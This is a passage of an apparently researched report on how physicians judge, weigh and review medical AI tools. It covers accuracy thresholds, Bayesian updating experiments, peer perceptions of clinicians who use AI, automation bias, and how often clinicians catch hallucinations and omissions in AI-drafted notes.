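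Another reason to require a margin is that a tool may perform worse in use than in testing. A triage tool that catches 95% of emergencies in testing but loses 11 percentage points with real callers would catch 84%, the same as the nurse in the Swedish vignette. Respondents who expect such a drop have good reason to demand a high test score.

Liability matters especially to physicians. In a survey of 519 clinicians by epocrates, which makes a drug-reference app, some feared having to answer for errors they could not fully control. Physicians in the AMA survey placed clear liability rules for AI errors among their top priorities for regulation. A physician who would take the blame for a tool's mistakes may reasonably want it to make very few. But that preference reflects who takes the blame, which lawmakers could change without making the tool more accurate.

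A model's blind spot affects more patients than a nurse's, but this difference in scale matters less than it first appears. If both miss 16% of emergencies, each patient faces the same average risk, however many hospitals install the model. The more important difference is that a model's errors may all fall on the same kind of patient, and a second copy would miss the same cases. Wind and colleagues found something close to this across different models, many of which made dangerous errors on the same questions. A developer who finds the flaw can also correct it everywhere at once. These seem better reasons to monitor a tool after installation than to set any particular accuracy threshold. The AMA's respondents also made such monitoring a priority.

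The main objection to a high threshold is that it can keep out tools that are better than current care. Suppose 1,000 people call about chest pain, 100 of them have an emergency, and a hypothetical AI has 90% sensitivity and 45% specificity.

| | Emergencies missed | Unnecessary referrals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nurse in the vignette | 16 | 594 |
| Hypothetical AI | 10 | 495 |
| Physicians' minimum for AI | 5 | 450 |
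| Public's minimum for AI | 0 | 450 |

The AI meets neither group's standard on either measure. But if it made the decisions instead of the nurse, six more people would get emergency care and 99 fewer would make an unnecessary trip. A hospital that waited for a tool that met the physicians' standard would go without those benefits in the meantime.

*Acceptable accuracy for medical AI* says in its introduction that a tool may be worth using even if it is no more accurate than a person, because modest accuracy can still reduce workload, save resources and give more people access to care. The right comparison therefore depends on what care patients would otherwise get. In a Chinese survey of 5,000 doctors, 89% of those in the largest cities were familiar with AI tools, compared with 97% in smaller cities. Li Zheng, who led the study and is a vice president of Gooddr, the physician platform that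 ran it, told City News Service's *Rx for Medical AI* that doctors with fewer specialists nearby can use AI as a second opinion.

However, the objection depends on the accuracy of the numbers in the table. If the hypothetical AI's sensitivity fell from 90% to 83% in use, it would miss 17 emergencies, one more than the nurse. Local validation, or testing a model on a hospital's own patients and workflow before relying on it, would reduce this uncertainty. A hospital that had done this could accept a smaller margin over human performance than one that had only the developer's figures.

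### What clinicians want to know about a tool

A physician who has settled on a threshold still needs to know what to do when the tool produces a result. In *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI* (November 2026), Mingels and Penders reanalyzed interviews held in the Netherlands in 2024 with eight clinicians and eight AI experts. The original study asked what information people need about AI decision support. Mingels and Penders looked at how participants decided which knowledge mattered and who was responsible for what.

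The clinicians wanted to know how to act on an output within their existing routines, while the AI experts tended to offer technical characteristics and performance metrics. Suppose a sepsis model estimates a patient's risk at 30%. A developer might explain how well the model ranks patients and how it performed on past records. The nurse wants to know whether 30% is high enough to call a physician, which tests to order, and what to do if the patient looks well. Good calibration would help her, but someone would still have to decide what to do at that level of risk.

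Clinicians valued tools that offered new insights suited to the situation, while developers prioritized performance metrics. What clinicians needed to know about a system varied with their role and setting, and some learned about it by experimenting with it at work.

With only sixteen interviews, the study can't show how common these views are. Interviewees have to bring up their own concerns, whereas survey respondents who see accuracy on a list are unlikely to call it unimportant. This may explain why larger surveys seem to contradict the study. Of the Australian dermatologists, 91% rated information on a tool's accuracy and performance as essential or highly important for trusting AI. Nearly as many, 90.2%, gave the same rating to information about a tool's limitations, which is closer to what a physician needs when deciding whether to follow its advice on a particular patient.

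Clinicians may also judge a tool by whether its output matches their views. *Stakeholder perspectives towards diagnostic artificial intelligence*, a review of interview studies, found no consensus on the minimum acceptable accuracy, but many participants measured a tool's credibility by how closely it matched clinicians' opinions. One clinician rejected feedback from software because "it is rarely right."

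Judging an AI tool by how often it agrees with its user works badly when the tool is more accurate than the user. Suppose an AI refers 95 of 100 emergencies, including all 84 that the Swedish nurse would refer. The AI is right about all 11 patients they disagree on. If the nurse treats her own decisions as correct, she will count 11 false alarms and never notice the five emergencies that both of them missed. She would need to learn what happened to the patients afterward to see that the AI was more accurate.

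Few clinicians can collect that kind of evidence themselves. In the Dutch study, the clinicians interviewed largely delegated trust and accountability to institutions, relying on others to have checked the system. Yet they reported having little legal or organizational support when an output was uncertain or wrong. Li similarly said that the obstacle in China was "the institutionalization of trust" rather than doctors' attitudes. She listed the hurdles as clinical validation, access to hospital systems, assigned responsibility and management procedures.

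Relying on an institution to test its AI tools makes sense only if it does so, and many clinicians have no way of knowing whether it does. In a survey described in Wolters Kluwer's *Clinicians and patients are calling for greater oversight in healthcare AI use*, 27% of clinicians knew of a published AI policy at their organization. Of those, 35% knew of guidelines for checking the accuracy and reliability of output. That is fewer than one in ten of all clinicians surveyed, though some hospitals may test their tools without telling staff.

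### Reasons for distrust

Errors in decision-making were the most common worry in *Attitudes Toward Large Language Models in Health Care* (Rao, Nwokemodo-Ihejirika and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 335 people in early 2025, more than two-thirds of them attending physicians. Three-quarters were concerned about errors, nearly as many about bias, about half about over-reliance, and 46% about a lack of transparency. The sample does not represent the profession well, because the researchers invited 22,918 people from the mailing list of a hospital innovation center and only 1.46% completed the survey. People on such a list are probably more interested in new technology than most of their colleagues, which makes their concern more notable.

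Many physicians want evidence from working clinics. In Ratnaparkhi, Moore and colleagues (2025), *The Perceived Roles of AI in Clinical Practice*, 81.1% of 941 physicians at US teaching institutions said that proof of AI's usefulness or success in practice would encourage them to use it. They answered in 2023, when few had permission to use AI at work. By early 2026 most US physicians were using it, but 88% of those in the AMA survey still said that validation of safety and effectiveness was important for adopting more. The questions differed too much to show a trend, but physicians evidently still want evidence even though most now use AI.

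Physicians also want to understand a system's output. In *Attitude and perception toward artificial intelligence among German physicians*, a survey of doctors with intensive care experience, about 87% agreed that the treating physician must always be able to understand an AI's results. Language models can write a clear explanation for nearly any answer, including a wrong one, so comprehensibility alone is not much protection against errors.

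For the Wolters Kluwer survey, the polling firm Ipsos questioned 203 physicians and 152 nurses over four days in March 2026, according to TechTarget's *Survey: GenAI governance falling behind rapid provider adoption*. Of these clinicians, 74% called hallucinations a major concern, and 43% worried about a lack of trustworthy source data. In addition, 74% expected "deskilling," the loss of clinical skills through over-reliance on AI, to be one of AI's greatest risks. Wolters Kluwer benefits from doubts about other sources because it sells UpToDate, a clinical reference that its report names as a place to check AI answers.

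In a survey by the AMA, which has no such product to sell, 88% of physicians were also at least mildly concerned about skill loss. Fierce Healthcare's *AMA: Physicians' use of AI doubled from 2023 to 2026* reports that 70% were concerned about current medical students and residents, but only 28% about themselves. Among early-career physicians, 35% were concerned about themselves. Trainees may be at greater risk because they could come to depend on a tool before learning to work without it. But experienced physicians may also underestimate how quickly their own skills could fade, and measuring that requires an experiment.

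The evidence on distrust of technology companies is less direct. In Rao's survey, 65.4% of respondents said professional associations should regulate language models in health care, and 29% said technology companies should. Respondents could choose more than one answer. Two-thirds had no confidence in existing oversight. But a physician could easily want her professional association to write the rules and still trust a company's product. *Investigating expectations and needs regarding the use of large language models*, a survey at Bavarian university clinics, reports concern about the influence of large technology companies, but only 36 of its 120 respondents were physicians.

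### Low trust and widespread use

Physicians use AI more than their stated distrust would suggest. According to Rai, only 37% of clinicians in the Elsevier survey considered AI tools trustworthy, though about half used them for work. The share who considered them trustworthy was 54% in Japan, 21% in the United Kingdom and 19% in the United States, where most physicians use AI professionally. Some physicians use unauthorized tools, a practice Petersson (2026) calls "shadow AI."

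Some reports exaggerate the contrast by how they count. Wyanoke Group's *New Study Finds AI Adoption Accelerating Among Health Care Providers* (2026) reports that 70% of US health professionals use AI while 81% have "moderate to low or very low trust" in it. Someone with moderate trust may be using the tool sensibly. The epocrates survey found that 82% of clinicians, and 89% of those who used AI, cited lack of trust as a problem. The company takes this to mean that most don't trust AI's output, but a clinician could call trust a problem for the profession while being fairly satisfied with the tool she uses. AI users might cite the problem more often because they have seen more errors. Their complaints included hallucinations and documentation errors, which fits that explanation.

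Physicians can also use a tool they don't fully trust for work in which mistakes are easy to catch or do little harm. In the AMA survey, only 17% used AI to assist with diagnosis, less than half the share who used it to summarize research. Just over 70% of the Swedish physicians had tried chatbots, but few used them in clinical decisions. They trusted chatbots about as much as the AI systems that now often interpret ECGs. However, looking something up is not clearly separate from making a decision, since the answer to a question about symptoms can easily change a diagnosis.

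Physicians can also use a tool without trusting it by checking its output. In the Wolters Kluwer survey, 77% of clinicians said they verified AI output, mostly by consulting a trusted database or following the links to its sources. But 73% were somewhat or very confident that they could judge whether an answer was clinically valid without an outside source. The survey did not test whether they could. A physician with that confidence may skip the check when she is busy and the answer sounds right.

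### What colleagues think of physicians who use AI

A physician may hesitate to use an accurate tool because of how it makes her look. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Peer perceptions of clinicians using generative AI in medical decision-making*, tested this in a randomized experiment with 276 clinicians at Johns Hopkins, a US hospital system. Most were physicians, and the rest were mainly physician assistants and nurse practitioners. Each read one of three versions of a vignette in which a physician assesses a patient with diabetes and recommends a new drug to lower blood sugar. The first version did not mention AI. In the second, the physician used generative AI as the main decision aid, and in the third, only to verify the decision.

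| Rating of the physician | No AI mentioned | AI to verify | AI as primary aid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clinical skill (1 to 7) | 5.93 | 4.99 | 3.79 |
| Overall competence (1 to 7) | 5.99 | 4.94 | 3.71 |
| Patient's overall healthcare experience (1 to 5) | 4.48 | 3.72 | 3.08 |

The recommendation was the same in the first two versions, so a worse choice of drug can't explain the drop of more than two points in skill and competence. The drop was about half as large when AI was used only for verification. Participants still saw some value in the technology. On average, they rated it 4.30 out of 7 for ensuring accurate clinical assessments, and 4.96 if an institution had customized it.

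Yang and colleagues suggest that observers give the tool some of the credit that would otherwise go to the physician. They cite earlier research in which people who sought advice seemed less competent even when the advice improved their decisions. The experiment didn't include a physician who consulted a colleague or a reference book, so it can't show how much of the penalty is specific to AI.

The participants were volunteers from one hospital system, recruited from a list of about 4,000 clinicians, and they answered in August and September 2024. As AI becomes routine, using it may be a weaker sign of a physician's skill, and Yang and colleagues expect attitudes to change. In the meantime, physicians have a reason to keep quiet about using AI, because reputation affects referrals. If they do, a colleague who later relies on the diagnosis would not know that a model contributed to it.

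## How physicians weigh a single AI recommendation

By the time an AI recommendation appears, a physician usually has some idea of what is wrong with the patient and must decide how far to change her mind. Her general opinion of AI doesn't determine that decision. If she knows how accurate the tool is, she can calculate how far she should change her mind, and researchers can compare what physicians do with that calculation.

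### How far a result should move a diagnosis

Suppose a physician thinks there is a 40% chance that her patient has an infection. A tool with 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity then gives a positive result. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence, is easiest to use with odds. The odds of something are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a 40% chance is 40/60, or 0.67. The rule is

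posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio,

where the prior odds are those before the result and the posterior odds are those after it. The likelihood ratio is how often the result occurs in patients with the condition, divided by how often it occurs in patients without it. For a positive result, that is sensitivity / (1 − specificity), or 0.80/0.20 = 4. The new odds are 0.67 × 4 = 2.67, which is a probability of about 73%. This is the tool's positive predictive value for patients like this one.

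For a negative result, the likelihood ratio is (1 − sensitivity) / specificity, or 0.25, and the probability falls to about 14%. A physician who started at 5% should move up to only 17% after a positive result, so she can give the result full weight and still think it is probably wrong about this patient.

The calculation works only if the tool adds evidence the physician hasn't already used. If it predicts an infection because of the same fever that made her suspect one, raising her estimate all the way to 73% would count the fever twice.

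### One accuracy, two labels

*AI adoption by human experts* (Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich, 2026), a discussion paper that has not been peer-reviewed, reports an experiment on how physicians make this kind of revision. It was run in late 2025 with 372 physicians from 21.5% of Denmark's primary care clinics. The physicians each read six vignettes about young women with symptoms of a urinary tract infection. For each vignette, they estimated the chance of a bacterial infection and said whether they would prescribe antibiotics. They then saw a test result, which the researchers had randomly set to positive or negative, and answered both questions again.

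For 193 of the physicians, the result came from a urine dipstick, a quick test they use routinely. For the other 179, it came from a hypothetical AI tool that predicted the laboratory's finding from the patient's medical records and current dipstick result. The tool gave a yes-or-no output and was not a language model. Both groups read that their test had 80% sensitivity and 60% specificity.

Physicians who saw a dipstick result changed their estimates by an average of 18.5 percentage points. Those who saw an AI result changed theirs by 7.6 points less, or 41% less. In the example above, a physician who would raise her estimate from 40% to 73% after a conventional test would raise it to only about 59% after an equally accurate AI prediction. If she prescribes antibiotics whenever an infection seems at least 65% likely, she would treat the patient after the conventional test but not after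 the AI prediction.

The 41% compares the two groups of physicians with each other, not with Bayes' rule. It could be just as large if the AI group had been right and the dipstick group had overreacted. To find out, Huang and colleagues fitted the equation

log(posterior odds) = δ × log(prior odds) + β × log(likelihood ratio).

If δ and β are both 1, this is Bayes' rule. A β below 1 means that physicians gave the result too little weight. The dipstick group was close to the rule, with a β of 1.07 for positive results and 1.12 for negative ones. In the AI group, β was 0.87 for positive results and 0.55 for negative ones. (The paper's text describes both as significantly below 1, but its own test for the positive results gives p = 0.127.)

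With 80% sensitivity and 60% specificity, the likelihood ratio is 2 for a positive result and 1/3 for a negative one, so a negative result is the stronger evidence. The table shows the fitted equation's predictions for a physician whose initial probability estimate is 40%.

| | After a positive result | After a negative result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bayes' rule | 57% | 18% |
| Dipstick group | 60% | 17% |
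| AI group | 56% | 28% |
| AI group, without those who largely ignored the tool | 63% | 24% |

On average, the AI group responded almost correctly to positive results, but this average combines two kinds of error. About a third (34.1%) largely ignored the tool, changing their estimates by less than three points in at least four of the six vignettes. Only 6.7% of the dipstick group changed their estimates that little. The remaining physicians in the AI group reacted too strongly to positive results and too weakly to negative ones.

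Huang and colleagues think physicians responded weakly to negative results because of their training. Medical students learn that a negative result on a sensitive test helps rule a disease out, and Danish physicians learn this about the dipstick in particular. They have no such rule for a new AI tool, and giving them its sensitivity and specificity was not enough. Fear of missing an infection could also make physicians discount a reassuring prediction. Huang and colleagues think this less likely, because positive and negative results shifted physicians' estimates by almost the same amount on the log-odds scale, as they would if physicians thought the two equally informative. But physicians who knew the results were not equally informative could have produced the same pattern if they discounted the negative ones out of caution.

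Some caution about the AI tool may have been reasonable. It used patients' medical records, and the vignettes had already told physicians about other illnesses and current prescriptions, so each prediction might have partly reflected information they already had. That would be a reason to discount positive and negative predictions alike, but the physicians who used the tool did not do this.

A low opinion of the stated accuracy doesn't explain the difference between the groups either. Before the experiment, physicians guessed on average that a dipstick had about 76% sensitivity and 50% specificity, so the AI tool should have looked slightly better than the test they knew. When asked what they had considered, physicians who used the AI result tended to mention its accuracy or its access to more data than they had. Those who ignored it more often expressed general skepticism ("I don't trust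 AI yet") or said they couldn't see how it worked. Nobody mentioned liability, which worries many American physicians, but Denmark compensates injured patients without blaming individual clinicians.

### Antibiotics and double counting

The smaller changes in belief affected some treatment decisions. Physicians who had planned to prescribe antibiotics changed their minds in 40% of cases after a negative dipstick result, and about 15 percentage points less often after a negative AI result, though this comparison is based on only 210 decisions. After a negative result, the final prescribing rate was also about four points higher in the AI group, from a base of 14%, but that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.09). After positive results, the label made no clear difference. The patients were fictional and had no true diagnosis, so the experiment can't show which prescriptions were mistakes.

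Each physician then assessed three more patients using an AI result and a dipstick result that always agreed. Half the physicians learned that the AI tool had already used the dipstick result, and saw a reminder on every decision screen. The others learned that the two results were independent. Both groups moved their estimates by about 21 points, even though two independent results are stronger evidence. If they had followed Bayes' rule, the group with overlapping results would have moved 7.3 points less.

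Physicians also treated a positive dipstick result as confirmation of the AI's result, even though the AI had already used it. In a small comparison using similar patients, they prescribed antibiotics in 8% of cases after a positive AI result alone, and about twice as often when they also saw the positive dipstick. More than 75% of physicians said it was important to see the dipstick result separately. A hospital that displays a model's inputs for transparency may therefore encourage staff to count the same evidence twice.

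### Which physicians ignored the tool

Huang and colleagues linked the answers to national records of consultations, prescriptions and hospital admissions. Physicians who used the AI result were more likely to work in clinics that held fewer phone consultations and examined more samples under a microscope. The evidence that their clinics held more email and video consultations was weaker.

Physicians' use of the AI result had no clear relationship with their age or gender, or with their clinic's antibiotic prescribing rate, use of second-choice antibiotics or rate of avoidable hospital admissions for urinary infections. These comparisons don't support the idea that the skeptics were better or worse doctors. But they cover only the AI group, and most of the records describe whole clinics rather than individual physicians. The researchers made 25 such comparisons, so about one would reach the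 usual standard of significance by chance.

The records also give some reason to trust the vignette results, because physicians who prescribed most often in the experiment worked in clinics that prescribed more antibiotics to similar patients. Still, the AI tool was imaginary, and the physicians couldn't see whether its predictions came true. After using such a tool for six months, a physician might trust it more or have better reasons to distrust it.

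### An earlier experiment with X-rays

In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) tested the effect of labeling advice as AI-generated. They recruited 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine in the United States and Canada. Each participant diagnosed eight chest X-rays with the help of written advice, which was right in six cases and wrong in two. Human experts had written all of the advice, but some participants believed it came from an AI system and others believed it came from an experienced radiologist.

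Radiologists rated the advice as lower in quality when it was labeled as coming from AI, but the label had no significant effect on their diagnoses. Among the other physicians, the label affected neither the ratings nor the diagnoses. The accuracy of the advice mattered much more. Radiologists did about 40% better with correct advice than with wrong advice, and the other physicians did about 38% better.

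Each physician saw two cases with wrong advice. In both cases, 28% of radiologists and 42% of the other physicians gave a wrong diagnosis, while 28% of radiologists and 17% of the others rejected the advice both times. Two cases per person are too few to sort physicians reliably into types, and without a group that received no advice, we can't tell how many of the errors physicians would have made anyway.

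The experiment contained no AI output, so it is historical evidence about labels and advice, not about how physicians respond to today's systems. It does show that a physician can think less of advice because it is labeled as AI and still follow it. A survey would have measured the radiologists' skepticism but not whether they followed the advice.

### Learning from what happens to patients

Physicians who trust an AI too much or too little might correct this by watching what happens to their patients. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested this in two experiments with a total of 223 self-reported physicians recruited through the survey platform Prolific. Participants treated 60 fictional patients with an invented disease. An AI system had supposedly classified 30 patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and 30 as having low sensitivity. Participants chose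 whether to give each patient the drug and immediately learned whether the patient recovered.

The classification had no bearing on how well the drug worked. In the first experiment, 70% of patients in both groups recovered with the drug and 20% recovered without it. In the second, 70% recovered with or without it. At the end, participants rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. Vinas and colleagues took the difference between the recovery rates with and without the drug as the correct answer, which was 50 in the first experiment and 0 in the second.

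| | "High sensitivity" | "Low sensitivity" | Effect size (d) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Experiment 1 (105 people): share treated | 89% | 56% | 0.91 |
| Experiment 1: rated effectiveness (correct: 50) | 69.5 | 51.0 | 0.70 |
| Experiment 2 (118 people): share treated | 78% | 37% | 0.95 |
| Experiment 2: rated effectiveness (correct: 0) | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0.69 |

Here d is the average difference divided by the standard deviation of the participants' differences. By convention, a d of 0.8 is large, so the label had a large effect on treatment and a medium-to-large one on beliefs about the drug.

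In the first experiment, following the AI's classification made it look correct. Participants treated most of the "high sensitivity" patients and only about half of the others. At those rates, about 65% of the first group and 48% of the second would recover. A physician who compared the two groups would conclude that the AI was right, although she had caused the difference by giving the drug to more people in one group. She needed to compare only the treated patients, 70% of whom recovered in each group.

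That comparison would have been imprecise even with perfect records. A typical participant treated about 27 patients in one group and 17 in the other. With so few patients, chance alone could easily produce a gap of more than 20 percentage points between the groups' recovery rates. A participant who began with good reason to trust the classification could reasonably still believe in a modest difference at the end of the experiment.

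The participants' error is harder to excuse in the second experiment. A typical participant treated about 35 patients and left 25 untreated, and treated and untreated patients recovered at the same rate. That should have been enough to rule out a highly effective drug, but participants rated its effectiveness at 67.6 for "high sensitivity" patients and 47.2 for the other group. Some may have misunderstood the scale and reported the percentage of treated patients who recovered, without subtracting the recoveries that would have happened anyway. That percentage was about 70, close to the rating for "high sensitivity" patients in both experiments. This would explain why participants rated a useless drug as effective, but not why they rated it as more effective for one group.

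Participants in the first experiment rated the AI's reliability at 3.65 out of 5 on average. Neither that rating nor their general attitude toward AI predicted how often they gave the drug. Physicians who consider themselves skeptical of AI may therefore be no better protected than other physicians.

The experiments can't show that the AI label caused the problem, because no group saw the same classification without it. Vinas and colleagues had earlier found the same pattern among lay people using a classification without an AI label, which suggests that any official-looking label might have the same effect. The task was also very artificial. Participants knew nothing about the disease, had no patient histories, and could easily have assumed that someone had tested the classification. Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that deferring to it might have been sensible, but still think the recoveries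 should have influenced the final ratings more.

### Why both kinds of error occur

The Danish physicians gave AI too little weight, while many of the North American physicians accepted wrong advice and Vinas's participants kept believing a false classification. These results conflict only if physicians have one fixed level of trust in AI. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) separates the possible outcomes when a person answers first and then sees advice that disagrees:

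| First answer | Advice | Person keeps the first answer | Person switches to the advice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct | Wrong | Correct self-reliance | Over-reliance |
| Wrong | Correct | Under-reliance | Correct reliance on AI |

The same group of physicians can both reject correct advice from an AI and give up correct answers when the AI is wrong. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), physicians answered questions with and without a language model. When they were wrong and the model was right, they adopted its answer 64.3% of the time. When they were right and the model was wrong, they kept their own answer 64.6% of the time.

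The physicians also judged whether the sources cited with each answer supported it. When they thought at least one did, they adopted correct advice 77% of the time, compared with 34% when they thought none did. But they also resisted wrong advice less often, 35% of the time compared with 92%. The citations seem to have made physicians more willing to follow the model whether or not it was right. However, physicians who already found an answer convincing may have judged its sources more generously, so the citations may not have caused all of the difference.

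The task also determines which mistake a study can detect. The signal in the Danish experiment was informative by design, so ignoring it was an error. Trials with planted errors, such as *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, mainly measure how often physicians accept bad advice. An average from either kind of study is a poor measure of calibrated reliance, which *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) calls "appropriate reliance".

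The AI label probably matters most when physicians have little else to judge by. In the Danish experiment, they saw only the word "positive" or "negative", without the reasoning behind it, and their opinion of the source strongly influenced how much weight they gave it. In Gaube's experiment, physicians had both the X-ray and a written diagnosis to compare. That should have made wrong advice easier to catch, but Gaube and colleagues suggest that the advice may have led physicians to look for signs that confirmed it. If so, the label would matter less than the content of the advice. No one has tested this explanation by varying both the label and the type of output in one experiment.

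Physicians' existing beliefs also affect how they weigh a recommendation. Danish primary care physicians see urinary infections often and could form an estimate from the symptoms alone. Vinas's participants had never heard of the disease, so the AI's classification was almost the only information they had. Experience also seems to have helped in the X-ray study, where radiologists were less likely than the other physicians to follow every piece of wrong advice.

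Physicians also have beliefs about the tool. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Do I Trust the AI?*, asked 37 physicians and trainees at different levels of expertise to evaluate written case analyses by several language models. Models with higher benchmark scores seemed more capable to them, but each further gain in score made less difference to their impressions. Such impressions could lead a physician to give almost equal weight to recommendations from a good model and a much better one, although the more accurate model should influence her more.

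Finally, it matters whether physicians reach their own answer before they see the AI's. The Danish physicians had to enter an estimate first, while Gaube's participants saw the advice along with the X-ray. In *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia's biomedical informatics department, the researcher Xu reports that people deferred more to AI when they saw its recommendation first. Physicians did too, particularly when a language model's explanation came first.

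Recording a physician's own answer before she sees the AI's advice also makes reliance easier to measure. If she sees the advice first and agrees with it, no one can tell whether she followed it or would have reached the same conclusion herself. If she answers first and her answer matches the advice, the case still doesn't show whether she relies on it, because she had no reason to change her mind. Another approach is to withhold the advice on some cases. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) reports an experiment in which 228 physicians each saw AI advice on all but one randomly chosen case, so the remaining case showed how they decided without it.

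Making a diagnosis before seeing an AI's recommendation doesn't reliably protect a physician from bad advice. In a small pilot study from 2021, *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights*, general practitioners diagnosed skin lesions before and after seeing a fictitious AI's opinion. When the AI was wrong, the share of correct diagnoses fell by 24 percentage points, and the physicians' confidence rose.

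## How often clinician review catches errors

AHRQ, the US agency for research on health care quality, cautions that people do not always review AI output effectively and consistently. Researchers can measure reviewers' effectiveness much as they measure that of a screening test. The detection rate, the share of a model's errors that the reviewing clinician notices, is equivalent to the test's sensitivity.

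### The errors that remain

Review removes some of a model's errors, but it can also add errors when a clinician changes something that was right. The number left afterward is

errors remaining = E × (1 − d) + C × s,

where E is the number of wrong outputs, d is the detection rate, C is the number of correct outputs, and s is the share of correct outputs that review spoils. The formula assumes that a clinician who notices an error also fixes it properly.

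Studies of clinician review have reported that clinicians noticed 16% of model errors in one case and 82% in another. If a model produces 1,000 outputs and 50 are wrong, clinicians who fix every error they notice would leave 42 errors at the lower rate and 9 at the higher rate. More errors would remain if clinicians also made some of the 950 correct outputs wrong.

| Share of correct outputs spoiled | Errors left at 16% detection | Errors left at 82% detection |
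| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 42 | 9 |
| 0.5% | 47 | 14 |
| 2% | 61 | 28 |

A reviewer who catches 16% of the model's errors but introduces errors into 2% of its correct outputs leaves more errors than the model made. She reduces the total only if she introduces errors into fewer than about 0.8% of the correct outputs. For a reviewer who catches 82% of the errors, the limit is 4.3%.

In an older pilot study of mammogram reading, *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists’ decisions*, the AI's suggestions were correct for 73% of decisions. Radiologists were right 78% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 28% of the time when it was wrong. Per 1,000 decisions, the AI alone would make 270 errors. The radiologists would correct 76 of these but make 161 errors where the AI was right, for a total of 355. However, they were reading the images themselves and did not have to consult the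 AI, whereas a clinician checking a finished note would probably leave most correct sentences alone.

Editing can also remove useful information from a draft. JUCM describes a South Korean study in which six emergency physicians wrote discharge notes for 50 cases, both from scratch and by editing a language model's drafts. The edited notes scored higher than the manual ones for completeness, correctness, conciseness and clinical utility. But the edited notes scored slightly lower for completeness than the unedited drafts (4.23 compared with 4.34 out of 5). The physicians may have cut some details on purpose, so the lower score doesn't prove that they introduced errors.

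The result of review also depends on how many errors the model makes. For *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) recruited 50 doctors to compare 450 model-written notes with transcripts of the consultations. Two doctors checked each note sentence by sentence, and a senior clinician settled disagreements. An error counted as major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected.

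| | Total | Major | Major errors per 100 notes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hallucinated sentences | 191 | 84 | 19 |
| Omitted sentences | 1,712 | 286 | 64 |

Hallucinations were more likely than omissions to be major, but most major errors were omissions because omissions were much more common. If clinicians caught 16% of the 370 major errors, 311 would remain in the notes, compared with 67 if they caught 82%.

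The notes came from 18 versions of the system, some much worse than others. Rewriting the model's instructions between two versions cut the number of major errors in 25 notes from 28 to 11. Clinicians reviewing the notes would have to catch 61% of the major errors, without adding any, to achieve the same reduction.

### Detection rates in simulations and in an emergency department

The 16% figure comes from a study published in *npj Digital Medicine* in September 2026. *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* (Ashoo, 2026) reports that junior clinicians in simulated encounters detected 15.8% of the hallucinations in medical information generated by GPT-4o, and that 13% of the clinicians found none. The detection rate did not improve as the clinical stakes rose.

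A low detection rate would be less worrying if clinicians caught mainly the dangerous errors. If they catch harmless and dangerous errors at the same rate, review removes only about one in six of the dangerous ones. But the study tested junior clinicians in a simulation, and Ashoo, a physician, warns against generalizing to experienced attending physicians.

Practicing primary care physicians did somewhat better in a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues but still missed most errors. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 physicians from a hospital system in the Baltimore-Washington area each received 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, which they could edit before sending. Four drafts contained errors. On average, the physicians failed to fix two-thirds of the flawed drafts, and only one fixed all four.

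At least 13 of the 20 physicians missed each error, so one unusually difficult draft can't account for the misses. The physicians also seemed unaware of a problem, since 90% agreed in a survey that the drafts were trustworthy and 75% that they were safe to use.

*Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026), posted on medRxiv in October, reports a trial of clinician review during real care in a pediatric emergency department. The researchers randomly assigned 153 children to have their discharge documents assembled from standard templates or drafted by a language model, and analyzed 117 of them, 58 in the model group. Clinicians removed 18 of 22 unsupported statements the model had added (82%) but corrected only 6 of 22 abbreviations it had expanded wrongly (27%).

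| Setting | Type of error | Share caught |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Junior clinicians, simulation | Hallucinations | 16% |
| Primary care physicians, simulation | Errors in message drafts | 33% |
| Emergency clinicians, real patients | Wrong abbreviation expansions | 27% |
| Emergency clinicians, real patients | Unsupported additions | 82% |

The detection rates in the emergency department are imprecise because there were only 22 errors of each type. The 95% confidence intervals run from about 61 to 93% for unsupported additions and from 13 to 48% for wrong expansions. These ranges don't overlap, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The average detection rate, 55%, is too low for unsupported additions and too high for wrong expansions.

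The difference also makes sense because a physician who has just examined a child is likely to notice a symptom that nobody mentioned. A wrongly expanded abbreviation can be harder to catch because it is based on something that was in the chart. "MS," for instance, can stand for morphine sulfate or multiple sclerosis, and a physician who remembers writing it may read on without checking how the model expanded it.

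The trial's assessors rated no discrepancy in the 117 final records for physicians as seriously consequential, even though 16 wrong expansions remained after review. This suggests most of the remaining errors did not matter much in this setting. But with only 58 AI-assisted records, there would be about a 31% chance of finding no serious discrepancies even if 2% of such records contained one. The trial also took place at a single center and did not follow patients' health after discharge.

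Human review has caught most of the important errors in some other documents. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in clinical documentation, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. Speech recognition errors often make no sense in context, so a reader can notice them without knowing anything about the patient, but a language model's false sentences usually make sense.

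### How the definition of an error changes the detection rate

To calculate a detection rate, researchers need to know how many errors there were to find. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) audited three commercial AI scribes in *One note in three* and found that the count depends heavily on what qualifies as an error. They ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through the products and had AI models search the resulting 565 notes for mistakes. Two models then tried to refute each suspected mistake that seemed sufficiently important. By this strict standard, 31.3% of the notes contained at least one error.

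The researchers repeated the check on a sample of the suspected errors, using the same model with more lenient instructions. The share it accepted as errors rose from 9.3% to 79.0%. Depending on the standard, between 28% and 97% of the sampled notes contained an error.

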